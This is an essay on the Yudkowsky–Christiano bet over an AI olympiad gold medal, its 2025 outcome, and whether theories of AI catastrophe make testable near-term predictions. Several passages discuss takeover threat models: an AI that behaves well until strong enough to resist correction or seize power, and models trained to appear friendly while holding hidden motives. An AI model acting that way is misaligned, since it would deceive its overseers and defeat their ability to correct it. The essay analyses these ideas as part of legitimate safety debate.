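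Careful wording could have dealt with both worries, but the bet would still have settled a question that mattered little to either man. Christiano said he wouldn't be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology for some time and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year. He would find it crazy if someone spent $1 billion and was then earning $100 billion a year, or spent $100 million and took over the world. A race between chatbots and taxis would not test whether such jumps happen. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were still only sketching pictures of the future, so that someone could look back in five years and judge who had sounded right.

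### How they arrived at the olympiad

Theorem proving was a better subject for a bet because Yudkowsky had an expectation about it. He thought the field still needed a technique comparable to the combination of neural networks and tree search that made AlphaGo possible. He wouldn't have been surprised by a run of shocking results in 2023, followed by a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano planned to extrapolate from published results along fairly straight lines. His median guess was that in five years automated solvers would solve about 10% of olympiad-type problems, excluding geometry and one kind of inequality that is easy for computers.

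They could base a bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build an AI that wins gold. Metaculus put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%, and that he had found the Metaculus figure absurd and doubled it. Neither he nor Christiano cared about the contest's rule that developers must release their system publicly before the olympiad. Yudkowsky was forecasting AI ability, not developers' willingness to share it.

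Christiano first estimated about a 1% chance of a win in 2024. He soon raised this to 2%, and gave less than 4% for a win by the end of 2025. He then looked up past contest papers and found that four solved problems, rather than the usual five, had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered. He also considered whether a very impressive theorem prover could have won each contest from 2011 to 2020. He judged that a win seemed possible in two of the contests, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. Four more contests would take place before the end of 2025, giving an AI several chances at a paper that suited it, so he raised his forecast for gold to 8%.

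He stayed at 4% on a narrower claim, that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those four contests. This was closer to his actual belief that the hardest olympiad problems are very difficult for machines. Among people, solving them is strongly correlated with winning gold, but a computer can solve most geometry problems and many inequalities by brute force, without the insight a student needs. A former medallist who had sat on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that five of the problems on the 2015 paper were of kinds that suit dedicated programs. A machine might have scored 35 points out of 42 on it while still being far from able to solve the sixth.

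To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, Christiano set a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

Early in 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved two olympiad problems, Christiano wrote out the terms of the bet. An AI built before the contest would have to be capable of winning gold, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The stake was reputation, not money. The two had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make some surprising predictions of his own, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

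### What the bet was worth

Christiano suspected that after a win Yudkowsky would want more credit than the numbers justified, and invited him to publish a higher probability beforehand. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

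The amounts are so unequal because both men expected no gold, and that outcome would hardly distinguish their forecasts. If Yudkowsky had said 32%, he would have stood to gain two bits from a gold medal and lose about 0.44 without one. Christiano's research in the old papers also helped him, since at his earlier figure of 4% he would have lost two bits on a gold medal instead of one.

One such bet can't establish much. Even if 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky's average gain was only

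0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

At that rate he would need nearly ninety independent bets to move an outsider from even odds to 20 to 1. Christiano had imagined a larger set of eight bets, each on an event he put at 4% and Yudkowsky at 12%. If none of the events happened, Christiano would come out ahead by a factor of two, and if one did, Yudkowsky would by a factor of about one and a half. They never found the other seven bets. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely difficult to find any event in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

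Christiano at first proposed that readers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if there was none. This rule follows from averaging their forecasts and, after each event, multiplying each man's weight by the probability he gave to the outcome. One reader called the change far too strong, given how little work either man had put into the question, and said he would use factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the rule to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable to "just not update much one way or the other".

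He was right to retreat. The factor of two measures how much better 16% did than 8%. It applies to the men's views of superhuman systems only if those views produced the two numbers. Yudkowsky got his by doubling a Metaculus figure, and Christiano's depended heavily on how many problems a student needs to solve to win gold.

### July 2025

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the year's six problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved problem 6.

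Yudkowsky won by the terms each man had stated in advance. He had given a probability above 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and it existed by July. Christiano's version required a gold-medal performance from a system built before the contest. When an OpenAI researcher announced the result, one reader thought it fell slightly short of the bet's standards, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording. Christiano had also said that if AI won gold in some of the four years but not all of them, and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would change his mind in Yudkowsky's direction, but by somewhat less.

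Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was right. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule. The rule mattered more in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. But Christiano gets no bits for this forecast, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem.

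*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that the medals showed little that was new. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On his scale, the five solved problems rate between 5 and 25, which is easy to medium, and problem 6 rates 50, or "brutal". An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, exceptionally hard one. In Chen's data, which begin in 2000, only one other olympiad had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. The results therefore show only that the models' ability lies somewhere between medium and brutal.

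Earlier systems had already worked at this level. In May 2025 Google had reported that its Deep Think system solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the hardest of the five problems and got substantial partial credit on two others when the testing site MathArena gave it several attempts. Google's specialised system, AlphaProof, had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so the result doesn't even show that general language models had caught up with it. Epoch AI also found nothing surprising in the proofs. For problem 1, a student can explain in one sentence that removing a line from the edge of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. Their reliability did seem to be an advance, because each was allowed a single submission and completed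 five proofs without a logical gap.

This argument concerns what people learned in July 2025 that they hadn't known in May, but the bet compared forecasts from 2021, when Christiano thought gold by 2025 very unlikely. If AI was close to gold by the spring of 2025, his forecast already looked bad by then, and Yudkowsky keeps his bit. The lopsided exam still supports Christiano's complaint that gold is a noisy measure. A model that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would solve four problems in an ordinary year, which is enough for gold only in some years.

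### Dates and speeds

The bet was about *timelines*, the dates by which AI gains particular abilities, whereas *Takeoff Speeds* is about how fast things move once AI is near human level. People often confuse the two because Christiano expected both later dates and a smoother takeoff than Yudkowsky did, but a person can hold either belief without the other. For example, a gradualist who expected rapid, steady progress could have put the probability of gold at 40%, and someone who expected a sudden break in the 2050s could have put it at 2%.

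Many people without Yudkowsky's theory also expected gold sooner than Christiano did. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet, though he guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. An early trader on a play-money market about the bet thought the price of 58% was too high and pushed it down to 40%. Anyone who said 40% beat Yudkowsky by log₂(0.40 / 0.16), or about 1.3 bits, a larger margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano. An outsider who rewards the most accurate forecaster would therefore rank that person above both men, whatever that person thought about takeoff.

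The result has some bearing on takeoff, since Christiano's low number partly expressed his general doubt about big jumps. If AI reached gold by a jump, that doubt made his forecast worse. If it got there by steady steps, he underestimated the pace but could still be right that progress is gradual. The record looks more like steps: two olympiad problems by early 2022, four out of six in one contest in 2024, a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad in May 2025, and five out of six in July. But the systems differed in kind and the problems in difficulty, so these results can't be plotted as a single trend. Steady steps wouldn't refute Yudkowsky either, because he expects the decisive break at a higher level of ability.

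A better question about speed had come up in the September chat. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best people at it, as he thought had happened between chess and Go. Christiano offered to predict how long AI would need to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist, and to let Yudkowsky bet against him. That bet would have measured how quickly AI passes through the human range, which is much closer to what they disagreed about. Christiano and colleagues dropped it without naming a number of years, because Yudkowsky worried that someone would collect the historical data and both men would then extend the same trend.

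## Should insight about superhuman systems show up in predictions about present ones?

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent two months looking for bets and found one, on a contest that had little to do with their main disagreement. They may have given up too early, or Yudkowsky's view of superhuman systems may imply nothing unusual about AI in the next few years, in which case more searching wouldn't have helped. His critics see that lack of near-term implications as a serious weakness, while his defenders reply that many sound theories have the same limitation.

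### The argument for near-term implications

The critics' argument has two premises and two steps that build on them:

1. The insight concerns minds, learning or optimisation in general. (*Optimisation* here means searching for whatever best achieves some goal.)
2. Present AI systems are examples of these things.
3. So a person who has the insight should predict present systems better than people who lack it.
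4. If she doesn't, that is evidence that she lacks the insight.

Yudkowsky can't easily reject the first premise, because he claims his theory applies very widely. In 2021 he told Ngo that the structure behind expected utility is simple and therefore carries over to situations that only weakly resemble the original one. His evidence was that humans, whose brains evolved for life on the savanna, landed on the Moon. If the structure carries over that far, one would expect it to apply to language models too.

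Ngo and Yudkowsky then argued for most of an hour about what the theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky said that successful advance predictions were rare because people had already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which specifically implies that people will enjoy sex. A critic gives the theory no credit for this because everyone already knew it. Yudkowsky thought such a critic fails to imagine other possible outcomes, such as organisms evolving to enjoy rolling down hills.

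Ngo agreed that old facts can support a theory, but worried that people easily overestimate how much the facts favour a theory they find elegant. He thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection. He expected a deep theory to apply in unexpected areas, as evolution and probability theory do. It would be "very strange", he said, if a theory led to strong claims about things we can't yet verify but didn't help us understand anything we can.

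Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and how likely they are, and divide its limited resources accordingly. But he hedged this with "by default, usually, roughly", and named no system or date. He also pointed out that natural selection and human beings are the only two known examples of general optimisation to learn from. Ngo replied that this made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either of them.

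Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should work out which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests, but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. This rule is sensible, but it is in some tension with his probability below 10% that some unforeseen development would save humanity. He explained that the number was low in large part because people were so unprepared to use a lucky break. That judgement about institutions doesn't come from expected utility theory.

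Christiano made a related complaint when he was trying to arrange a bet. He said that his view of AGI came from beliefs that also bear on near-term questions, so he expected to forecast those questions better than Yudkowsky. Christiano thought it was "an important asymmetry" if Yudkowsky's view was unrelated to every near-term question on which they differed. In that case, Christiano had accepted a risk of being proved wrong that Yudkowsky had not. But the asymmetry helps Christiano only if his near-term beliefs really do support his view of superhuman systems.

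Four years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the harshest version of this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky had published that year with his colleague Nate Soares. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that has some support from the systems we have, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists. They call a theory of how neural networks learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent ones.

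### Theories that fix the end and not the path

The first reply is that some insights are about where a process ends. Yudkowsky and Soares open their book by distinguishing hard calls from easy calls about the future, and Quirk quotes two of the easy ones in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you can be confident that you won't win. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will have melted.

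The ice cube shows that an end can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. But the physics that gives the end also says quite a lot about the steps. Suppose you drop 20 grams of ice at 0 °C into 200 grams of water at 80 °C, in a glass that loses no heat. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, and warming a gram of water by one degree takes 4.18. The final temperature *T* therefore satisfies

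200 × 4.18 × (80 − *T*) = 20 × 334 + 20 × 4.18 × *T*

where the left side is the heat that the hot water gives up and the right side is the heat that melts the ice and warms the meltwater. This gives about 65 °C. The same calculation for the moment when half the ice has melted gives about 72 °C. It doesn't say when that moment will come, because that depends on the shape of the cube and on whether anyone stirs. So an outsider who doubts the final figure can check the theory halfway, even though it supplies no dates.

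Radioactive decay is similar. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, you can't say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. The same theory implies that about half of a large batch of such atoms will decay in the first minute, which anyone can check by counting.

Yudkowsky's defenders often point out that a person can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but can predict that it will beat her. That confidence, however, comes from a long record of games and from rules that define winning. Barnett, arguing against MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) before he wrote the 2025 essay, asked why anyone should picture AGI as a single opponent in a game that only one side can win. Until someone answers that, the chess example explains how the outcome of AGI could be predictable but doesn't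 show that it is.

An end-point theory doesn't have to forecast arbitrary events, such as next year's income from chatbots. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say beforehand where in the sky it will appear, even if he doesn't know its colour, and people would be right to ask him. They can fairly ask Yudkowsky for something comparable, a relation between training and behaviour that should hold along the way, regardless of timing.

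### Theories that apply only past a threshold

The second premise is that present systems are examples of what the insight is about. Someone can reject this by arguing that the dangerous behaviour starts only above some level of ability. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

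Barnett and colleagues argued in the Mechanize essay that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch a system plotting to kill everyone. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, replied that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. On this view, an AI would behave much the same today whether or not it would seize power if it could.

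Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, uses a thought experiment to make a similar point about progress in AI, in a later conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published in the same series. Suppose there is an algorithm, unlike current approaches, that would let a computer do science as well as people without needing enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world. Before anybody finds it, a universe that has the algorithm and one that doesn't could produce the same benchmark scores and company accounts.

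The first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, is a real example of a threshold. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and a number in the software grew too large for the space allotted to it. An engineer who had spotted this beforehand would have had no reason to predict that Ariane 4 would fail. Her forecasts of Ariane 4 launches would have matched everyone else's, and colleagues who judged her by those forecasts might have ignored her.

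So a true insight about a threshold can fail to show up in ordinary forecasts. But the engineer had a specific mechanism in mind, and her colleagues could have tested it before launch by running the software on the new rocket's planned flight path. People who believe in an AI threshold are in a similar position if they can say which part of present training will fail and why. If they can say only that something will fail, they are asking for more trust than the engineer needed.

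Barnett and colleagues also doubt that the threshold is sharp. They point out that nobody can simply switch off Microsoft, but Microsoft can't conquer the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle region, where people can observe problems and correct them. If they are right, the premise holds for systems in that region even if it fails for today's. Someone who believes in the threshold should then make predictions about the middle-region systems before they arrive.

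### What a failed prediction counts against

The third step assumes that people without the insight would make worse predictions, which may not be true. Yudkowsky expects people to look for a way around a regulation that stops them making money, and he sees this as a consequence of his theory. But any shopkeeper would predict the same from common sense. If common sense covers all the near-term cases, someone whose deep theory is right about every one of them will still predict no better than her rivals.

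Suppose, though, that she makes a distinctive prediction and it fails. The fourth step treats this as evidence against her insight, and physicists don't always reason that way. Consider a heat engine that runs between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin. By Carnot's limit, it can turn at most

1 − 300/600 = 50%

of the boiler's heat into work. If an inventor shows an engine that seems to manage 60%, a physicist will conclude that it has a hidden source of energy.

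The physicist has made a new claim that can be tested, even if she seems to be refusing to accept evidence, because people can take the engine apart and look for the hidden source. If they find nothing, and other sealed engines keep beating the limit, she will have to give up the theory. John Wentworth accepted the same kind of test for expected utility when he made an advance prediction about bacteria. A cell often has one chemical pathway that turns substance A into B and another that turns B back into A. Running both at once wastes energy, so the obvious prediction is that the cell shuts one of them down. Wentworth generalised this to whole networks of reactions, predicting that one can assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Where this fails, he expected biologists to discover that the cell gets something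 useful from the apparent waste. If they looked and found no such benefit, he said, it would be a very big strike against the theory.

Physicists also have a long record of engines that obeyed the limit, so they have good reason to suspect the inventor first. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difference when he told Ngo that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and the conversation would be over.

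A prediction can also fail because something outside its theory happens first. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AI could become very powerful through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. Powerful AI then came from neural networks and huge amounts of computing power, with no such loop. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been correct about self-improvement but that self-improvement was the wrong subject, because something more boring happened first. Ngo answered that the argument was incorrect because it relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would matter more. The miss does not refute the theory of self-improvement. But forecasting catastrophe requires judging which theory will govern what happens, and the miss is evidence about how well Yudkowsky does that.

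Some failed forecasts are less informative. In the same conversation, he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, but robot taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. He based that forecast on his expectations about dates and regulators, so its failure is evidence against those expectations and hardly any evidence against expected utility.

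### When "unfalsifiable" is a fair charge

In June 2024, the AI alignment researcher Vojta Kovarik asked LessWrong readers, *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect?* He wanted examples of theories that we know to be true but that people in a slightly different situation couldn't have tested. One of his examples was a community that has always lived in an underground bunker. Its members see things fall but see nothing to suggest that all objects attract one another, so Newton's theory would look strange and untestable to them. One reply described astronomers about 100 billion years from now who can no longer see any galaxy but their own. Their evidence would suggest that all matter sits in one lump, though billions of other galaxies exist.

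The bunker example is weaker than Kovarik intended. A reader pointed out, and Kovarik agreed, that the inhabitants could perform Cavendish's experiment, which measures the tiny gravitational pull between heavy balls in a laboratory. A theory can seem untestable because nobody has thought of the test, so it makes sense to keep looking for one before concluding anything about AI. The future astronomers do have no test available. Their case shows that an untestable claim can be true, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe the claim.

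Kovarik thought that suspicion of untestable claims is often useful because it protects people from conspiracy theories and wishful reasoning. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton objects to making falsifiability the whole test, because evidence supports theories in ways too complicated for one simple criterion to separate good theories from bad ones. A LessWrong discussion, *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, includes the complaint that whenever someone rules out one route to catastrophe, believers find another. One reply was that enough evidence could still change the probability, even if no single result could refute the idea.

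A common defence on LessWrong is that the charge of untestability applies equally to both sides. If Dan and Gita expect the same things until superhuman systems arrive, no test before then can distinguish their views, so Gita can't cite the lack of a test as a reason to prefer her own.

One critic of this defence used the claims that Jesus will return and that he won't. A return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but a quiet day refutes neither. The defender answered that a quiet day still counts slightly against the first claim. The same holds for AI. Suppose Dan gives catastrophe a 5% chance each year and Gita gives it 0.1%. After ten quiet years, the likelihood ratio is

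(0.95 / 0.999)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the outcome favours Gita by about 1.65 to 1. In principle, then, ordinary survival distinguishes the two views, but slowly, and the one event that would strongly favour Dan leaves nobody to record it.

The defence is right when the two sides' forecasts really are the same. But the charge is fair when someone counts events as support for her view and would not have counted the opposite outcome against it. In MIRI's online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of recent models behaving badly and say that their theory predicts such behaviour. They also argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's motives, because companies train models until they talk that way.

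The two claims can be consistent. Suppose their theory gives some kind of bad behaviour a 20% chance of appearing by a certain date and the rival theory gives it 2%. If it appears, that favours their theory by a factor of ten. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, which is only mild evidence against their theory. Good behaviour must still count somewhat against it, and the less they say it counts, the less likely they must have thought the bad behaviour was.

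Barnett and colleagues are inconsistent too. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it would most naturally lead us to expect AIs plotting murder today, and that we rarely see this. If the theory does imply such plots, it is falsifiable and the evidence is against it. Their better complaint is that the theory's proponents never wrote down whether it implies them.

### What equal forecasts leave undecided

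Suppose Dan and Gita agree about everything before superhuman systems arrive. An outsider starts with a 10% probability that Dan is right about catastrophe. Over the next few years, twenty events happen, and Dan and Gita had given each one the same probability. Every likelihood ratio is 1, so she still gives Dan 10%. A second outsider who started at 60% stays at 60%. The outsiders' disagreement could survive any number of near-term results, because it comes entirely from their starting probabilities and how they judge the arguments.

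Arguments can still shift outsiders' estimates. If the first outsider thinks Dan's case would be three times as likely to survive years of expert criticism if it were true as if it were false, its survival moves her odds from 1:9 to 1:3, or from 10% to 25%. But no one can score the factor of three, and people may put it anywhere from one to ten depending on whether they find the case irritating or elegant.

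Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a friendly AI of hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. Generosity and a murder plot would both explain the cookies, but the plot is absurd because we have known many colleagues and almost none were poisoners. We have no such experience of superhuman systems, and AIs, unlike the colleague, are trained until they act friendly. The comparison therefore assumes that the outsider should start with a low probability of hostile motives in AI, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

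However, complete agreement is rarer than it sounds, because people who agree on each question separately could still disagree about combinations. Suppose Dan and Gita both give a 50% chance to each of two abilities that an AI might gain next year. Gita thinks the abilities are independent, so she gives a 25% chance to the AI gaining both. Dan expects abilities to arrive together, so he gives 40% to both, 40% to neither and 10% to each ability alone. If the AI gains both, the result favours Dan by a factor of 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. If it gains exactly one, the result favours Gita by a factor of 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5.

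### Testing the beliefs underneath

Yudkowsky's view of superhuman systems depends on more general beliefs about training and skill. Even if the view itself implies nothing about the near term, these beliefs might, and both sides could forecast the results of experiments that test them. The tests below are examples.

One such belief is that nobody can reliably predict an AI's goals from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there is a "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and the preferences an AI ends up with. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which doesn't contain what an animal learns during its life, while AI training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like upbringing,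 and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. answers that societies have had less success when condemning extramarital sex.

To test this, researchers could give forecasters the full training data and written aims for several dozen models, then ask them to predict what each model will do in situations unlike any in training. If the forecasters do much better than people who haven't seen the data, the belief loses support. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that they were writing about mature AIs. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test on successive generations of models, and each side would have to say beforehand whether it expects the forecasts to get better or worse.

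Another belief, which Yudkowsky holds, is that skill at pursuing goals spreads easily to unfamiliar subjects because the underlying pattern is so simple. Ngo suggested that people pursue goals in new surroundings only because they can reflect on what they are doing or because the new surroundings strongly resemble the old. Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for planning warehouse deliveries, then measuring whether it gets better at something remote, such as finding faults in electrical circuits. They would compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra training on a task that involves no planning. If the warehouse score rose by 30 points, someone who shares Yudkowsky's belief might expect the circuit score to rise by 10, and a doubter might expect a rise of one or two. The researchers would have to choose the second subject carefully, since the model's training data,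 which includes most of the internet, already covers nearly every subject.

The third belief is Yudkowsky's advance prediction to Ngo that AIs which solve many novel problems will weigh values and probabilities in a roughly consistent way. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, because it will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began. Researchers could offer models thousands of such choices and count how often their preferences are circular. Yudkowsky's prediction implies that circular preferences should become rarer as models get better at novel problems, even when the researchers change the wording of the choices. Someone who thinks that models mostly imitate human text might expect the rate to stay near the human level. The two sides would have to agree on how low the rate must be to count as "roughly consistent".

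Results like these could change an outsider's estimate a lot. Suppose she thinks the case for catastrophe needs all three beliefs, treats them as independent, and gives each a probability of 60%. She also gives a 50% probability that these beliefs, if true, lead to disaster in superhuman systems, which no present experiment can test. Her probability for the whole case is then 0.6³ × 0.5, or about 11%. If the experiments raised each belief to 90%, it would rise to about 36%. If one belief fell to 10% and the others stayed at 60%, it would fall to about 2%. It could not rise above 50%, even if she became certain of all three beliefs, because the last step would still be untested.

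## Does demanding testable predictions favour gradualist views?

Experiments like these take time to arrange. Meanwhile, outsiders mostly compare the two views using published trends, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power. One complaint is that this comparison favours gradualists from the start. Gita can extend any trend line, so she has a forecast for every measured quantity. In an uneventful year most of her forecasts are about right, and she seems to have won. Dan expected an uneventful year too, but he gets no credit, and the event that would prove him right may come too late for anyone to change their mind.

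Yudkowsky ran into this problem in 2021 while he and Christiano were looking for a bet. Christiano expected highly automated factories, and then automated construction of factories, before AI could end the world. Yudkowsky agreed that if Tesla were preparing a factory that could copy itself, including its mines and chips, that would clearly favour Christiano's view. But he pointed out that this test "only allows you to be right, and not for me to be right". He thought some signs would favour his own view but would come late.

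The complaint could mean that demanding testable predictions leads people to false beliefs, or only that it gives gradualists more chances to speak. A simple calculation shows how these problems differ.

### What ten smooth years are worth

Suppose Gita gives a 90% chance that some measure of AI progress will stay close to its trend next year, and Dan gives 88%. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.88, or about 1.02. After ten smooth years in a row it is

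(0.90 / 0.88)¹⁰ ≈ 1.25

An outsider who began at even odds would now give Gita's view a probability of about 56%. If the trend breaks in some year, the likelihood ratio is 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2 in Dan's favour, which cancels the evidence from about eight smooth years.

So likelihood ratios don't inherently favour Gita. If Dan's 88% is exactly right, the evidence will on average favour him, but only by about 0.003 bits a year. At that rate, it would take about 1,400 years to move the outsider from even odds to 20 to 1 in his favour.

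The bias comes from over-counting quiet years. Someone who just counts wins will score ten smooth years as ten wins for Gita and none for Dan. Someone more careful may still guess wrongly what probability Dan gives to a smooth year. If she assumes that anyone who talks about sharp breaks expects one every other year, she will use 50% instead of 88%, and ten smooth years will seem to favour Gita by (0.90 / 0.50)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. Dan can prevent this mistake by publishing his 88%.

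She can also count the same quiet year many times. If twenty charts stay smooth for ten years and she treats them as 200 separate observations, she gets about 90 to 1. But the charts probably moved together, because the same few companies kept building larger versions of the same kind of model.

Gradualists do have more testable predictions to offer. Gita can publish fifty forecasts a year, and people who see them come true may start to trust her about superhuman systems as well. Dan has fewer forecasts to publish. Yudkowsky said that much of what sounds bold in his position is really ignorance. When other people insisted that the final stage of AI development couldn't possibly start in 2022, he replied that it wouldn't surprise him, which is hard to score as a prediction.

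However, Gita also has fifty chances to be wrong. And if Dan would have given the same fifty numbers, her successes don't favour her view over his, because they only show that she can extrapolate a trend, which he never denied. Similarly, Christiano said that if he and Yudkowsky really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite those years as evidence for his own view.

### Finding a smooth measure afterwards

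Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that people can usually find some measure that makes the past look smooth. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although nobody can measure it directly. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Later, somebody works out the right measure and finds that the growth rate never changed.

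Gita can call this a smooth trend and Dan can call it a sudden upheaval, and both are right. But if Gita can pick her measure after the event, nothing that happens in any year can count as evidence against her view. Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything". He expected that if the world ended the way he predicted and somebody survived, that person would fit a curve through the last three years and say everything had gone according to trend.

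He was similarly suspicious when Christiano measured the strength of Go programs in *stones*, the extra pieces that a weaker player receives as a handicap. He wondered whether somebody had searched the past for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. DeepMind's programs still stood out as a jump when he compared them with that older trend. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 rating points a year, and DeepMind's later system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five. Nick Bostrom had extended the same sort of trend in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and concluded that programs might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two years later. So a measure that people choose in advance can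 reveal a break from the trend.

People who expect breaks can also choose their evidence after seeing the results. Christiano and colleagues record that in November 2021 Yudkowsky said a program called EfficientZero, if the reports were true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to modern AI. EfficientZero learned Atari games from far less play than earlier programs needed. But the two men hadn't agreed beforehand how quickly the amount of play needed should fall, so nobody could say how far the result departed from Christiano's expectations. A couple of weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano, so he was at least counting evidence for both sides.

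Christiano replied that the objection about measures should produce many bets. Suppose some measure always turns out to have been smooth, but nobody knows in advance which one. Then for any measure named today, a gradualist should give a higher probability of smoothness than Yudkowsky does. Christiano could name measures, and the two could bet on each.

Say they name twenty, and the lines are independent. Gita gives each a 90% chance of staying smooth, and Dan gives 70%. If fourteen stay smooth and six break, the likelihood ratio is

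(0.70 / 0.90)¹⁴ × (0.30 / 0.10)⁶ ≈ 22

in Dan's favour. If eighteen stay smooth, the result favours Gita by about 10 to 1. Either result would tell an outsider far more than a decade of quiet on one chart, because here the two forecasts really differ.

Yudkowsky doubted that such lines would capture what he cared about. He thought that once people treat a benchmark as a target, its scores tend to stay on trend but become a worse measure of the ability they were meant to track. He was more interested in milestones, and compared gradualists to someone who can extend a graph of human brain size but can't say when humans will land on the Moon. His better example was a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations per second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010. Computers reached it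 on schedule, but humanlike AI didn't arrive at the same time.

This shows that a correct trend forecast can leave the important question open, but that doesn't excuse Dan from naming a milestone. Christiano said Yudkowsky was free to reject money and benchmarks, but that he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose anything else.

### How to bet on a break

Betting on sudden breaks in a trend requires some idea of how often they happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 historical trends and found ten events that each produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly that far, so the record crossing time fell suddenly from a fast ship's to an aeroplane's when one did. Another was the Paris Gun, a German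 weapon of the First World War that sent shells far higher than anything before it but had little military effect. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that people often cite as a breakthrough, didn't make the list.

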